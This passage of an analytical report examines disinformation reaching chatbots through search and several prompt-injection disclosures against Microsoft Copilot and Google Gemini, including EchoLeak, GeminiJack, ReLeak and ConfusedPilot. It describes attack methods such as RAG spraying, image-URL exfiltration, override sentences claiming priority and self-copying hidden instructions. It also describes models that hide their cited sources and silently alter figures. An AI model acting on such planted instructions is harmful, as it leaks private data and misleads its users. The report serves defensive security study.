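| Wording | One third neutral, one third assuming the claim, one third seeking misinformation | All neutral |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
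| Answers that repeated a claim | 151 of 450 (34%) | 21 of 416 (5%) |
| Answers with links to Pravda | 56 of 450 (12%) | 34 of 416 (8%) |

The choice of prompts could produce most of this difference. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that repeats false claims in answer to 5% of neutral prompts, 30% of prompts that assume the claim and 65% of prompts that seek misinformation would have a rate of 33% on NewsGuard's mix but 5% on neutral questions alone. These percentages are invented, and readers can't check them against NewsGuard's report because it doesn't break down its results by type of prompt.

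Some evidence suggests that a question's wording also affects retrieval. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports tests by ISD, a research institute, with 300 queries in five languages. Almost a quarter of the queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views led to Kremlin-attributed sources, compared with just over 10% of neutral ones. A loaded question probably leads the assistant to search in loaded terms, which match propaganda better than they match careful reporting.

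The wording of the questions is unlikely to explain everything. Both teams asked a neutral question about a staged video, namely whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated the claim as fact, although NewsGuard may have picked a striking example for its report.

Timing may have helped the chatbots in the later study. NewsGuard published its audit in March, so by late April there was more reliable coverage of these claims. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) describes an informal test that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot called the Azov and Truth Social claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

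The scoring rules differ too. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if the answer labels the claim misinformation, so the criticism seems fair only for answers with milder warnings.

The two audits differ much less in how often chatbots linked to Pravda than in how often they repeated the claims. Two of NewsGuard's chatbots never cite sources, and excluding them raises its link rate from 12% to about 16%, still only twice the other study's. The chatbots therefore retrieved Pravda pages at fairly similar rates in both audits, and the larger difference was in whether their answers adopted the claims.

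A repeated claim also doesn't have to come from Pravda. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to the Pravda network. Only Copilot and Grok linked to it. They gave four false answers between them, and the study's figures imply that all four linked to Pravda.

The study's sample is also effectively smaller than 416 answers, because many were repeats. Copilot cited Pravda all eight times for each of three questions. There were 52 distinct pairings of a chatbot with a question, and Pravda links appeared in five of them. A different set of 13 questions could easily have changed the result. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and warn against generalising from it.

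### Data voids and deliberate flooding

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids. They argue that if grooming had worked, links to the network should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only with narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and not with the three questions on widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

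This is good evidence that the network hasn't broadly changed models' answers. It's weaker evidence against deliberate influence through search, because a planted page should surface mainly where few other pages cover the subject. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target these data voids but doubt that Pravda does, since it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the topic.

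A publisher that large doesn't need to target data voids deliberately, though. If only one in a thousand of its 3.6 million articles covered a subject that nobody else did, it would fill 3,600 voids a year. The two explanations are compatible, since data voids explain where the pages surface and flooding is one way to have a page ready in each void.

The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy. If missing coverage is the main cause, paying for journalism on neglected subjects should help, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend. They also warn that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so alarm about grooming may help the propagandists.

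### Measurements from 2026

The 2026 figure most specific to Pravda is about 7%. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that NDR, a German public broadcaster, ran 30 queries and found that chatbots cited the network in two. The rate is close to the 8% in the Harvard journal, although 30 queries are too few for a firm estimate.

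In July, Demos, a British think tank, tested AI models on narratives from a different Russian outlet. The outlet, which is under EU sanctions, presents itself as a human rights foundation but was set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, Demos asked five models questions based on 50 of the outlet's narratives, in English, French and German. About 17% of answers used the outlet's material in ways that could spread its propaganda, and 52% rejected or refuted the false claims. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.

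The highest rates come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions chosen because they were data voids, meaning that Kremlin-aligned sites promote the claim and mainstream media barely cover it. Of 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims, about 70% repeated the claim.

That figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the rates were 48% and about 34%. The rates for all answers are easier to compare with the 5% from 2025 and are still much higher. The choice of subjects is a likely reason for the difference, so the study measures what happens inside a void and doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter one.

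Mistral was also inconsistent. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, it sometimes stated the claim as fact, sometimes attributed it to the Russian defence ministry with or without a warning, and sometimes found no evidence for it. A single check could therefore miss the problem. Counting links could also miss it, because Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations.

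American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that ordinary chatbot use in the EU produces about 504,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate combines survey data, search trends and ISD's overall finding that Russian state-attributed content appeared in 18% of responses. The group calls it conservative, partly because it assumes that each person who uses chatbots for news does so only once a month. But the 18% comes from a test set that included queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views. Using ISD's rate for neutral queries would cut the estimate to just under 300,000. Both estimates include answers that debunk the Russian content they contain.

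Blocking known propaganda sites may not keep their claims out of an assistant's answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. Yet the answers agreed with the false claim about as often with the list (10 of 34) as without it (13 of 34), although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. NewsGuard had warned in 2025 that blocking Pravda wouldn't remove claims that the network had copied from elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had been citing Pravda pages, so a claim from a blocked site could still reach an assistant through Wikipedia.

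## Email and shared files from outsiders: EchoLeak and GeminiJack

A company can avoid the problems of open web pages by having its assistant answer from internal material. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, answers only people inside the organisation. It retrieves from their email, stored files, internal sites and chat history. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024.

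An employee's mailbox counts as internal, but outsiders write much of what is in it. Anyone who knows the address can add to what Copilot may read, even though they can't query Copilot themselves. Spam filters probably don't keep many of these people out. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the attacker sends plain text with no malware attached, so the email contains little that a filter would flag.

The pump supplier in the earlier example needed someone in purchasing to save its PDF to a shared folder. Copilot can search an email without anyone saving it. But Copilot searches the mailbox of the employee who is asking, so, unlike a shared file, an email to one person can affect only that person's answers unless someone forwards it.

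### From an email to stolen data

In January 2025, researchers at the security startup Aim Security built a working attack on Copilot that began with a single email, and reported it privately to Microsoft. They named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Goldman (2025) broke the news in Fortune on 11 June, describing EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Zero-click means the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment, though in this attack they do have to ask Copilot something.

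*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the attack. Each of the attack's four stages worked because of an assumption in the system's design.

| Stage | What happened | What the design took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | An outsider's email landed in the employee's mailbox | Text in the mailbox is the company's own material |
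| Retrieval | The employee asked about a work topic, and Copilot retrieved part of the email | Relevant text is safe to place beside private text |
| Use of private context | The model followed an instruction in the email to pick out the most sensitive information in its prompt | Only the user and the company give instructions |
| Route out | The model put that information into the web address of an image, which the employee's browser requested automatically | An approved Microsoft address leads only to Microsoft |

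Microsoft's filters for injected instructions missed the message.

The researchers needed several attempts to find a way to send the data out. Their first version required the employee to click a link. They then tried an image, because browsers load images without a click, but Copilot's web page accepted images only from a list of approved addresses. A SharePoint address on the list would forward a request to an outside server, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that would do the same without an invitation. Microsoft's list restricted only the first address in the chain, so it did not stop these services from forwarding the request elsewhere.

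The attack could take anything in the model's prompt, including the earlier conversation, documents Copilot fetched and details such as the user's name. Much of what was at risk therefore depended on what the employee asked. Someone using Copilot to prepare a merger, for example, might expose its terms.

The employee had little chance of noticing the attack. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot left the email out of its cited sources. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen what looked like a broken image. Retrieved text can therefore affect the list of sources a user relies on to check an answer. Ask Astro had a similar weakness when it stored an author's name in the same text that a stranger could write.

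An outsider can't query the company's Copilot to test whether a planted email works, as they could with a public chatbot. EchoLeak partly compensated for this because the attacker could keep sending new versions until stolen data appeared in their server logs.

### RAG spraying

An email stored as a single embedding is close to the embeddings of only a few questions, so an attacker who sends one short email about expenses must wait for the employee to ask about expenses. Ravia considered studying the target to predict likely questions, but expected a poor retrieval rate.

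RAG spraying means spreading planted text across many subjects so that more questions will retrieve some of it. An attacker can send many emails or write one long email that the pipeline will cut into many chunks. Aim chose the long email. Each section was presented as a guide to a different workplace subject, such as onboarding new staff or taking a leave of absence, and contained the same instructions.

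Aim had to repeat its instructions in the email because the retriever can return one chunk without the others, as with the pump warranty and its limit. If the instructions had appeared only once, at the top, a chunk from further down would have reached the model without them.

A simple model shows how much spraying can help. Suppose an email has *m* chunks, each aimed at its own subject. Let *p_i* be the share of the employee's questions that concern subject *i*, and *r_i* the chance that such a question retrieves the chunk aimed at it. If no chunk turns up for any other subject, the chance that a question retrieves some part of the email is

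*p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p_m r_m*

Assume that each subject accounts for 4% of questions and each chunk is retrieved half the time. These numbers are invented.

| | Chance per question | Chance of at least one retrieval in 20 independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | 2% | 33% |
| Eight subjects | 16% | 97% |

Eight copies of the same chunk wouldn't have this effect, since all eight would be close to the same questions. Spraying also helps the attacker when an employee keeps asking about the same few subjects, because a long email will probably cover at least one of them, while a single chunk might miss them all.

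Ravia's team had first considered a subtler method, which was to make small random changes to the characters in a passage. These changes may leave the passage readable to a language model while moving its embedding a long way, so an attacker could scatter altered copies of one text across many subjects. In the team's test on an OpenAI embedding model, the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7. That is low for this model, which gave a higher score to two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science.

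The team couldn't use this method on Copilot because Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot's retrieval works. They didn't know which embedding model it used, or even whether it stored embeddings. Ravia presents the embedding-based explanation as a simplifying assumption.

The demonstration got Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics. Ravia doesn't report how many questions the team tried or how a short email would have done, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The result also doesn't confirm the explanation, because a search that matched keywords would also favour an email full of headings about common workplace subjects. This suggests that an attacker can spray a system without knowing much about how its retrieval works.

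### A low-privilege email and a high-privilege assistant

Ravia calls what happened after retrieval an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source cause a model to use trusted data in its prompt without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was the outsider's email, and the trusted data was everything else in Copilot's prompt. A false warranty term in a supplier's PDF wouldn't count, because it can mislead the employee without making the model use any private data.

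Ravia compares EchoLeak to setuid, a feature of Unix-like operating systems. An ordinary user can't edit the file that stores everyone's passwords, but can run a small program that edits it with the administrator's rights. The program is supposed to change only the user's own password. If the user can get it to do something else, the user has in effect borrowed the administrator's rights. Similarly, in EchoLeak, an outsider with no access to the company's files could use Copilot's access by sending an email.

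Document permissions didn't help. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so every permission check correctly passed. A check on who was asking would also have passed, because the employee really had asked a question.

Copilot is also harder to restrict than the password program. That program does one job, and its programmers can list the inputs it should accept. Copilot's job is to act on ordinary prose, much of which contains requests.

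Ravia agrees that EchoLeak is a form of indirect prompt injection but argues that a narrower term will help people design defences. He cites the example of the stack overflow, one kind of memory error. Once programmers had a separate name for it, they could build a specific defence, a marker value in memory that shows when an overflow has damaged the data around it.

The new term treats outside text that directs the model to data beyond that text as a warning sign, even if the wording isn't suspicious. But honest emails often do this too. A customer may write, "Please check this quote against last year's contract," and Copilot would need to look up the contract to draft a good reply for the employee. The definition handles this case because it depends on the user's consent, but software would have to work out what the employee had consented to, and few people spell that out. Controls on information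 flow instead restrict what text from each source can affect.

Aim also had a commercial interest in the idea, since it was developing a product to detect scope violations. Ravia's claim that existing guardrails can't stop such attacks is therefore not a neutral assessment of the market, though Aim's interest doesn't make the definition wrong.

### What Microsoft changed, and whether anyone was harmed

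Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral mention two kinds of change. One removes certain links and embedded images from incoming external content. The other, which they describe as reported rather than confirmed, lets organisations restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

The second change comes closer to the original assumption, because it can keep outsiders' text out of the prompt. It also limits Copilot more. A salesperson who turns off external email can no longer ask Copilot what a customer wanted, which may have been the main reason for using it.

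Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no setting available at the time would have prevented the attack. Windows Central's headline, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, might suggest that a careful administrator could have avoided it by changing the defaults.

Aim knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft said there were none. Microsoft is in the best position to know, since the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. Customers can't easily check, because the attack was designed to leave almost nothing for them to see.

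Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind and say that people had largely considered earlier prompt injection attacks theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. EchoLeak has no confirmed breach either, so by that standard it was theoretical too. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, considered it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. He seems right about the mechanism, but EchoLeak differed in that an ordinary email could start it and the victim didn't have to click anything.

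According to Willison, data theft becomes possible whenever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one would stop the theft. Companies buy Copilot for its access to private data, and much of the malicious text would arrive through channels they need for business, so the way out is usually the easiest of the three to block.

### GeminiJack and the documents that outsiders share

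Six months after EchoLeak became public, Noma Security, another AI security company, disclosed a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies. Noma called it GeminiJack. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that the attacker only had to send an email, a calendar invitation or a shared Google document.

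Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma's researchers as saying that organisations must configure in advance which sources the system can access, and that it then has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries".

Such a decision covers documents that don't exist yet. An administrator who connects Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs in March has also let the model read an invitation that a stranger will send in October. Outsiders can add to each of these sources, though the administrator may have thought of them as collections of the company's own documents.

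Sharing a document is an especially easy way for an attacker to get an employee's assistant to read it, because the document's owner decides who has access. When a stranger shares a file with an employee, the employee gains permission to open it. If the employee later searches through Gemini, the search can return that file even if it respects permissions.

The rest of the attack resembles EchoLeak. An employee runs a routine search, and Gemini retrieves the attacker's document and follows the instructions in it. The answer includes an image whose address contains private data, which the browser sends out when it requests the image.

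But GeminiJack could reach more of the company's records. Aim's email made Copilot pick out sensitive information already in its prompt, while Noma's document instructed Gemini to search the connected sources for terms the attacker had chosen. An employee's harmless search could therefore lead to the theft of documents on an unrelated subject, if the employee had access to them.

The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud platform that companies use to build their own search tools. Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it the same day. Google confirmed receipt in August, and Noma published its findings on 8 December, after the fix.

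Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google altered the way both products work with the systems that index and retrieve documents for them. It also reports that Google completely separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language model workflows or retrieval-augmented generation.

The separation means one of the two products no longer passes retrieved documents to a model in the way the attack required. The change to Gemini Enterprise is much harder to assess. In SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma's Sasi Levi says Google hadn't disclosed the technical details. Google might have excluded outsiders' documents from some searches, marked them as untrusted, or limited what Gemini could do after reading them. These measures would have very different effects on an attacker who only wanted to plant a false claim.

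There are no known victims of GeminiJack. The OECD (2025) lists *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* in its AI incident monitor as a hazard rather than an incident, because Google fixed the flaw before any reported harm. The OECD based this classification on press coverage, so it isn't independent evidence that the attack was never used.

### An invitation that waits for the right day

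In January 2026, researchers at Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in how Google's Gemini assistant handles calendar invitations. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sends an invitation with instructions in the event's description. Nothing happens until the user asks Gemini an innocent question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then reads the description along with the day's other events and follows the instructions.

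RAG spraying would be unnecessary here. A question about Tuesday's meetings calls for everything on Tuesday's calendar, so the invitation doesn't have to be more relevant than other documents to be included. The attacker only needs to choose a day the user is likely to ask about.

The data also left by a more ordinary route than in the earlier attacks, through the assistant's normal ability to create events and the calendar's normal sharing. Gemini wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event. Blocking outside addresses wouldn't have stopped the theft, because the data didn't have to leave through an image or an unfamiliar website. Google has since fixed the flaw.

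### ReLeak and the attacks that start with a link

The EchoLeak researchers returned to Copilot in 2026, by then working as Cato AI Labs because Cato Networks, a network security company, had bought Aim. *ReLeak*, a post by Vitaly Simonovich (2026) published on 3 December, reports their findings. The team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts.

ReLeak begins with an email from an outsider, just as EchoLeak did. When Copilot processes the email as part of a normal request, it can follow the instructions inside, fetch information that the employee has access to and send it out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three separate routes:

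- Copilot put private data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passed it on when it fetched the image.
- Copilot created a file containing a link with private data in it, and Microsoft's background software opened the link.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out from an environment that was supposed to have no outside connection.

The second route could work after the conversation had ended, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report *ReLeak*. Closing the chat or refusing to load images would therefore not have protected the employee. The team showed that each route worked alone but did not demonstrate all three together.

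Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft released the fixes between 17 September and 15 November, so each fix took between four and sixteen weeks. Cato knew of no affected customers.

ReLeak clearly rests on the same assumption as EchoLeak. Cato's researchers, quoted in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), said that Copilot treated retrieved content "as authority over its actions" and complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato has a reason to say this, since it sells protection against such attacks. The team also used AI agents, which may mean that simple attempts no longer worked, or only that agents had become a cheap way to search for flaws. Either way, an outsider's email could still direct Copilot more than a year after the first fix.

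Two other Copilot flaws from 2026 can look similar in headlines, but both attacks start with a click on a malicious link. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a link that opens Copilot with the attacker's instructions already filled in. Reprompt didn't affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The second flaw, SearchLeak, did affect them, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.

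| Disclosure | What the attacker supplies | What the victim does | Does it depend on outsiders' content in a source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | An email | Asks a work question | Yes |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | A shared document, an invitation or an email | Runs a search | Yes |
| Calendar case, January 2026 | An invitation | Asks about a day's meetings | Yes |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | A link | Clicks it | No |
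| SearchLeak, June 2026 | A link | Clicks it | No |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | An email | Makes a normal request | Yes |

Keeping outsiders' documents out of retrieval would have blocked the four attacks marked "yes", but not the other two, which used a link to put instructions straight into the prompt. Blocking a route by which data leaves can help against both kinds of attack. For example, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak route both used Bing to fetch an image address, though perhaps through different features.

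Outsiders could still change Copilot's answers even if every route for sending data out were closed. Suppose an attacker sends an employee in accounts a long email with sections on invoices, refunds and payment terms, each stating that a supplier has a new bank account. The employee later asks Copilot where to send a payment. The attack doesn't require any data to leave the company, or the email to contain any instruction to the model. EchoLeak showed that Copilot would retrieve a sprayed email for questions on several subjects, but it tested data theft and didn't measure how often Copilot would repeat a false claim. A colleague's document could plant the same claim, and an option that excludes external communications wouldn't block it.

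## Documents from colleagues and from AI assistants: ConfusedPilot and self-copying text in Word

An assistant that ignores outsiders' messages still reads everything the staff have written. Most of this is written in good faith, but it includes rough drafts and old figures. An employee who wants to mislead a colleague can also save a file in a folder the assistant searches. The usual safeguard for internal files is permission filtering, which returns only files that the person asking is allowed to read.

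Microsoft applies this filter to the index it builds for Copilot from the text-based files on an organisation's SharePoint sites. The filter follows the permissions the organisation has set. In 2024 Microsoft pointed out that these include permissions for outsiders, such as members of shared Teams channels.

### What a permission check leaves out

In a hypothetical company, an intern collects cost estimates from regional offices. The finance director can read all three folders below, but the intern can read only one.

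| Folder | Who can edit it | When the intern asks | When the director asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board papers | Director, company secretary | Withheld | Available |
| Closed accounts | Finance managers | Withheld | Available |
| Regional cost estimates | Finance managers, intern | Available | Available |

The intern types £240,000 for the Leeds office's third-quarter costs, when the real figure is £420,000. The director then asks Copilot what the office cost. She is allowed to read the estimates, so the filter lets the wrong figure into the prompt. It would also let the figure through if the intern had changed it on purpose.

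The filter still protects confidentiality, and it would have withheld the board papers from the intern. But permission to read a file is no evidence that its author knows the subject or is telling the truth.

The filter checks only whether the user may read a document. Anyone who can write to a document the user may read can therefore affect that user's answers. Senior staff can usually read more files, so more people can put text into their answers. This makes the director more exposed than the intern, and her decisions also matter more.

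Companies tend to worry about who can read their files, with good reason. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* describes how old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can let Copilot show staff files that nobody meant them to see. Microsoft tells administrators that good data governance is crucial for "appropriate, accurate, and compliant" responses, but the steps it lists are mostly about sharing and site ownership. Some may also improve accuracy, since clearing out unused sites removes stale documents and a valid site owner gives staff someone to ask. But an administrator could complete every step without removing the intern's figure.

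### A false sales report beside a true one

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested how a dishonest employee could affect Copilot's answers. The researchers, from the University of Texas at Austin and the security company Symmetry Systems, argued that vendors had focused on outside attackers. They generated a large collection of documents from a public question-answering dataset, stored it in SharePoint, and queried the commercial version of Copilot for Microsoft 365.

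ConfusedPilot describes a fictional clothing company. Alice, a regional manager, writes a report saying that fleece jacket sales rose in all three parts of her region, with northern sales up 65% to $11.1 million. She recommends expanding. Eve, who works in Alice's division, saves a conflicting report with a similar title. It gives northern sales as $1.1 million, down 65%, and recommends closing the region's sales operation. Bob, the executive sales director, can read both reports and asks Copilot how jackets are selling.

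Eve's false report was not enough by itself. Copilot's answer covered both reports and linked to each, so Bob could see that they disagreed. RoyChowdhury and colleagues reasonably assume that he would become suspicious and that questioning would expose Eve's report as false. This protection works only when a true report is available to contradict the false one. The finance director in the earlier example would have no such warning if the intern's file were the only one with the Leeds costs.

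In her next version, Eve wrote that her report took priority over every other document. Copilot then reported only her version and linked only to her file, wherever in the report she put that sentence. The researchers believe that Alice's report still reached the prompt and that the model left it out of the answer because of Eve's sentence. Eve didn't need edit or delete access to Alice's report.

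When Eve added an instruction not to cite her report, Copilot gave the false version without a link. When she marked the report as confidential, Copilot refused to discuss jacket sales, even though Alice's report had no such marking. An employee could therefore stop Copilot from discussing a subject by adding one file about it that is marked as confidential.

The paper's sample answers give northern sales as "$11.1 M, down by 65%", which combines Alice's revenue with Eve's decline and appears in neither report. This may be a copying mistake in the paper, which doesn't discuss it. If Copilot wrote it, the model blended the two sources and credited the result to Eve.

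The evaluation measures how long the attacks took to work, not how often they worked. With 100 genuine documents and one malicious one, Copilot began giving only the false version after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine documents and 50 malicious ones, it took 406 seconds. These times come from 2024, and Microsoft has since changed the models behind Copilot, so they are weak evidence of how easily the same sentences would work now.

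### Why the researchers call Copilot a confused deputy

The paper takes its name from the "confused deputy", a problem the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. A deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to act for other people, like the password program in Ravia's comparison. It becomes confused when someone with fewer permissions tricks it into using its permissions on their behalf.

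EchoLeak fits this pattern closely. Eve's attack fits it a little differently, because she gains some control over which of Bob's documents reach him and also exploits his trust in the assistant. Bob would probably question an email from a junior saleswoman saying that the region should close, but the same claim in a Copilot summary looks like it comes from the company's records.

The intern's mistake requires no confusion. A model that never followed instructions in documents would still repeat the wrong Leeds cost.

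Such a model would also be less useful. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that a user may want Copilot to follow a tutorial in the company's files.

### Answers from deleted company files

The researchers also deleted documents and kept asking Copilot the same question until its answer changed. In a separate test, they removed only the relevant text and kept the file. They did this with both false information and genuine information that a company might want to withdraw.

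| What they removed | How long Copilot's answers still used it | How long Copilot could still put it in a new document |
|---|---|---|
| The false document | 42 seconds | It couldn't |
| The false text, leaving the file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| The genuine document | 164 seconds | It couldn't |
| The genuine text, leaving the file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |

These delays are tiny compared with Ask Astro's, which kept deleted forum threads indefinitely. If Bob asked his question at a random moment in the eight hours after Eve deleted her report, he would have about a 1 in 680 chance of asking it within the first 42 seconds.

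Deletion helps Eve more if she waits until Bob has his answer. In the paper's example, the answer linked to the deleted file, so Bob would have a plausible citation that led only to an error page. RoyChowdhury and colleagues conclude that he couldn't identify the attacker. An administrator might be able to, because Microsoft says its systems can record Copilot's prompts, responses and referenced content, and can retain versions of the files. How long those records last depends on the organisation's retention policies.

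Microsoft's current documentation gives several update times. Microsoft says that new files on a SharePoint site that two or more people can access are added to the index daily, and that changes to files already in the index take effect immediately. The same page gives no time for deletions. For material from other companies' products, Microsoft warns that permission changes may take up to 24 hours to appear in Copilot, and that only a full crawl picks them up. Microsoft gives a 30-day limit for removing deleted items, but only for connector items in a preview of a feature called Topics.

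In the 2024 experiment, new files affected Copilot's answers within minutes, which suggests that the daily update schedule doesn't give anyone a day to review them. Copilot also uses keyword search and indexes for individual users, so a file may not have to wait for the daily update.

### Instructions that pass from one Word document to the next

Eve has to write her false report herself, but in July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that Copilot could be made to write further ones. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes a Word document with hidden instructions that Copilot follows when it uses the document as source material. In his demonstration, the instructions made Copilot change the report it was drafting and copy the same hidden instructions into it. When Copilot then used the finished report as a source, the same thing happened to the next draft.

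The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports that, in the test, Copilot halved every financial figure in a first-quarter report without telling the user. Måløy then started a second-quarter draft with only that report attached, not the original malicious document. Copilot again halved the draft's figures and added the instructions.

The instructions spread only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot and a document carrying them reaches the model. The user may attach the document, or Work IQ, the system that finds relevant material for Copilot, may select it from the user's OneDrive. In one test, Copilot searched for a quarterly report and also picked up the malicious file, a market analysis stored outside the folder with the other sources. A permission filter wouldn't have removed the file, because the user had permission to read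 it.

How far the instructions travel depends on how often staff reuse documents. Suppose that *r* later drafts use each affected document on average, and that a draft copies the instructions with chance *s*. Each affected document then produces an average of *r* × *s* more. If *r* is 2 and *s* is 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the spread eventually stops, after an average of

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

documents, including the original. If *r* is 3, the product is 1.2 and the average number of new ones grows with each round. These values are invented, but they suggest that a quarterly report or a template, which many people reuse, would be a much better carrier than a one-off letter.

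Halving every figure demonstrates the attack clearly, but someone in finance would probably notice, because a first-quarter figure repeated in the second-quarter report could end up at a quarter of its true value. An attacker trying to avoid detection could ask for a smaller change.

### What Microsoft changed in Word

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft 144 days before publishing it. His timeline, with missing details added from The Hacker News, shows how long each change worked.

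| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft launches a new editing mode, Edit with Copilot |
| 9 April | The original wording fails, but a new version that changes financial figures works |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | A modified version works on the newer GPT-5.6 |
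| 28 July | Måløy publishes and says the attack still works |

The July test used a newer model than GPT-5.5, which Microsoft had just installed as a fix, so it isn't direct evidence about that fix. It does suggest that a better model won't solve the problem for long. The Hacker News found no public record of the flaw in the main vulnerability databases, and Måløy's disclosure reports no real attacks.

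Måløy thinks Microsoft's approach has a basic limit. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he argues that a model must read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document has already influenced the model. Putting a second model in front as a guard only moves the problem to the guard, which also has to read the document. The ReLeak attacks, which Infosecurity Magazine reported that December, support his view.

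Yet an imperfect filter could still help against this kind of spread. In the earlier calculation with three reuses per document, a filter that cut *s* from 0.4 to 0.3 would bring the average below one. Many drafts would still go wrong, but the spread would tend to stop. That benefit would disappear if the attacker found wording the filter missed, as Måløy did twice.

The argument also doesn't apply to rules that don't depend on a document's content, such as one that keeps files from outside the company out of Copilot. Such a rule could stop the original market analysis, but it would let through the first-quarter report, which an employee had created inside the company.

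According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Microsoft replied that it blocks malicious instructions at several points and that customers should be cautious with unknown content and review Copilot's output. Måløy gives similar advice and adds that users should check attachments before they start. This is sensible for one or two files, but Word can draw on up to 20 files, emails or meetings for a single draft, and checking them all would take much of the time Copilot was supposed to save. The instructions in the demonstration were also in small white type, so a person could read the whole document without seeing them.

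### When an assistant's answer becomes a source

False information can return to the index without any self-copying instructions. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how this would happen at the clothing company. Bob asks about jacket sales, receives Eve's version and puts it in his own document. Eve then deletes her report, but Copilot can still find the false version in Bob's document, under the name of the executive sales director, and use it to answer other people. The researchers tested combinations of their attacks, for example by deleting a document after it had displaced the true one, but they didn't measure how far a false figure would spread through a company.

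The same loop could start from the intern's typing error. The director copies £240,000 from Copilot's answer into a memo for the board. A month later, a manager asks Copilot what the Leeds office cost, and it finds the same figure in two files. They seem to confirm it independently, although the memo's figure came from the intern's estimate. If the manager doesn't have access to the intern's folder, the filter would withhold the estimate and show only the director's memo.

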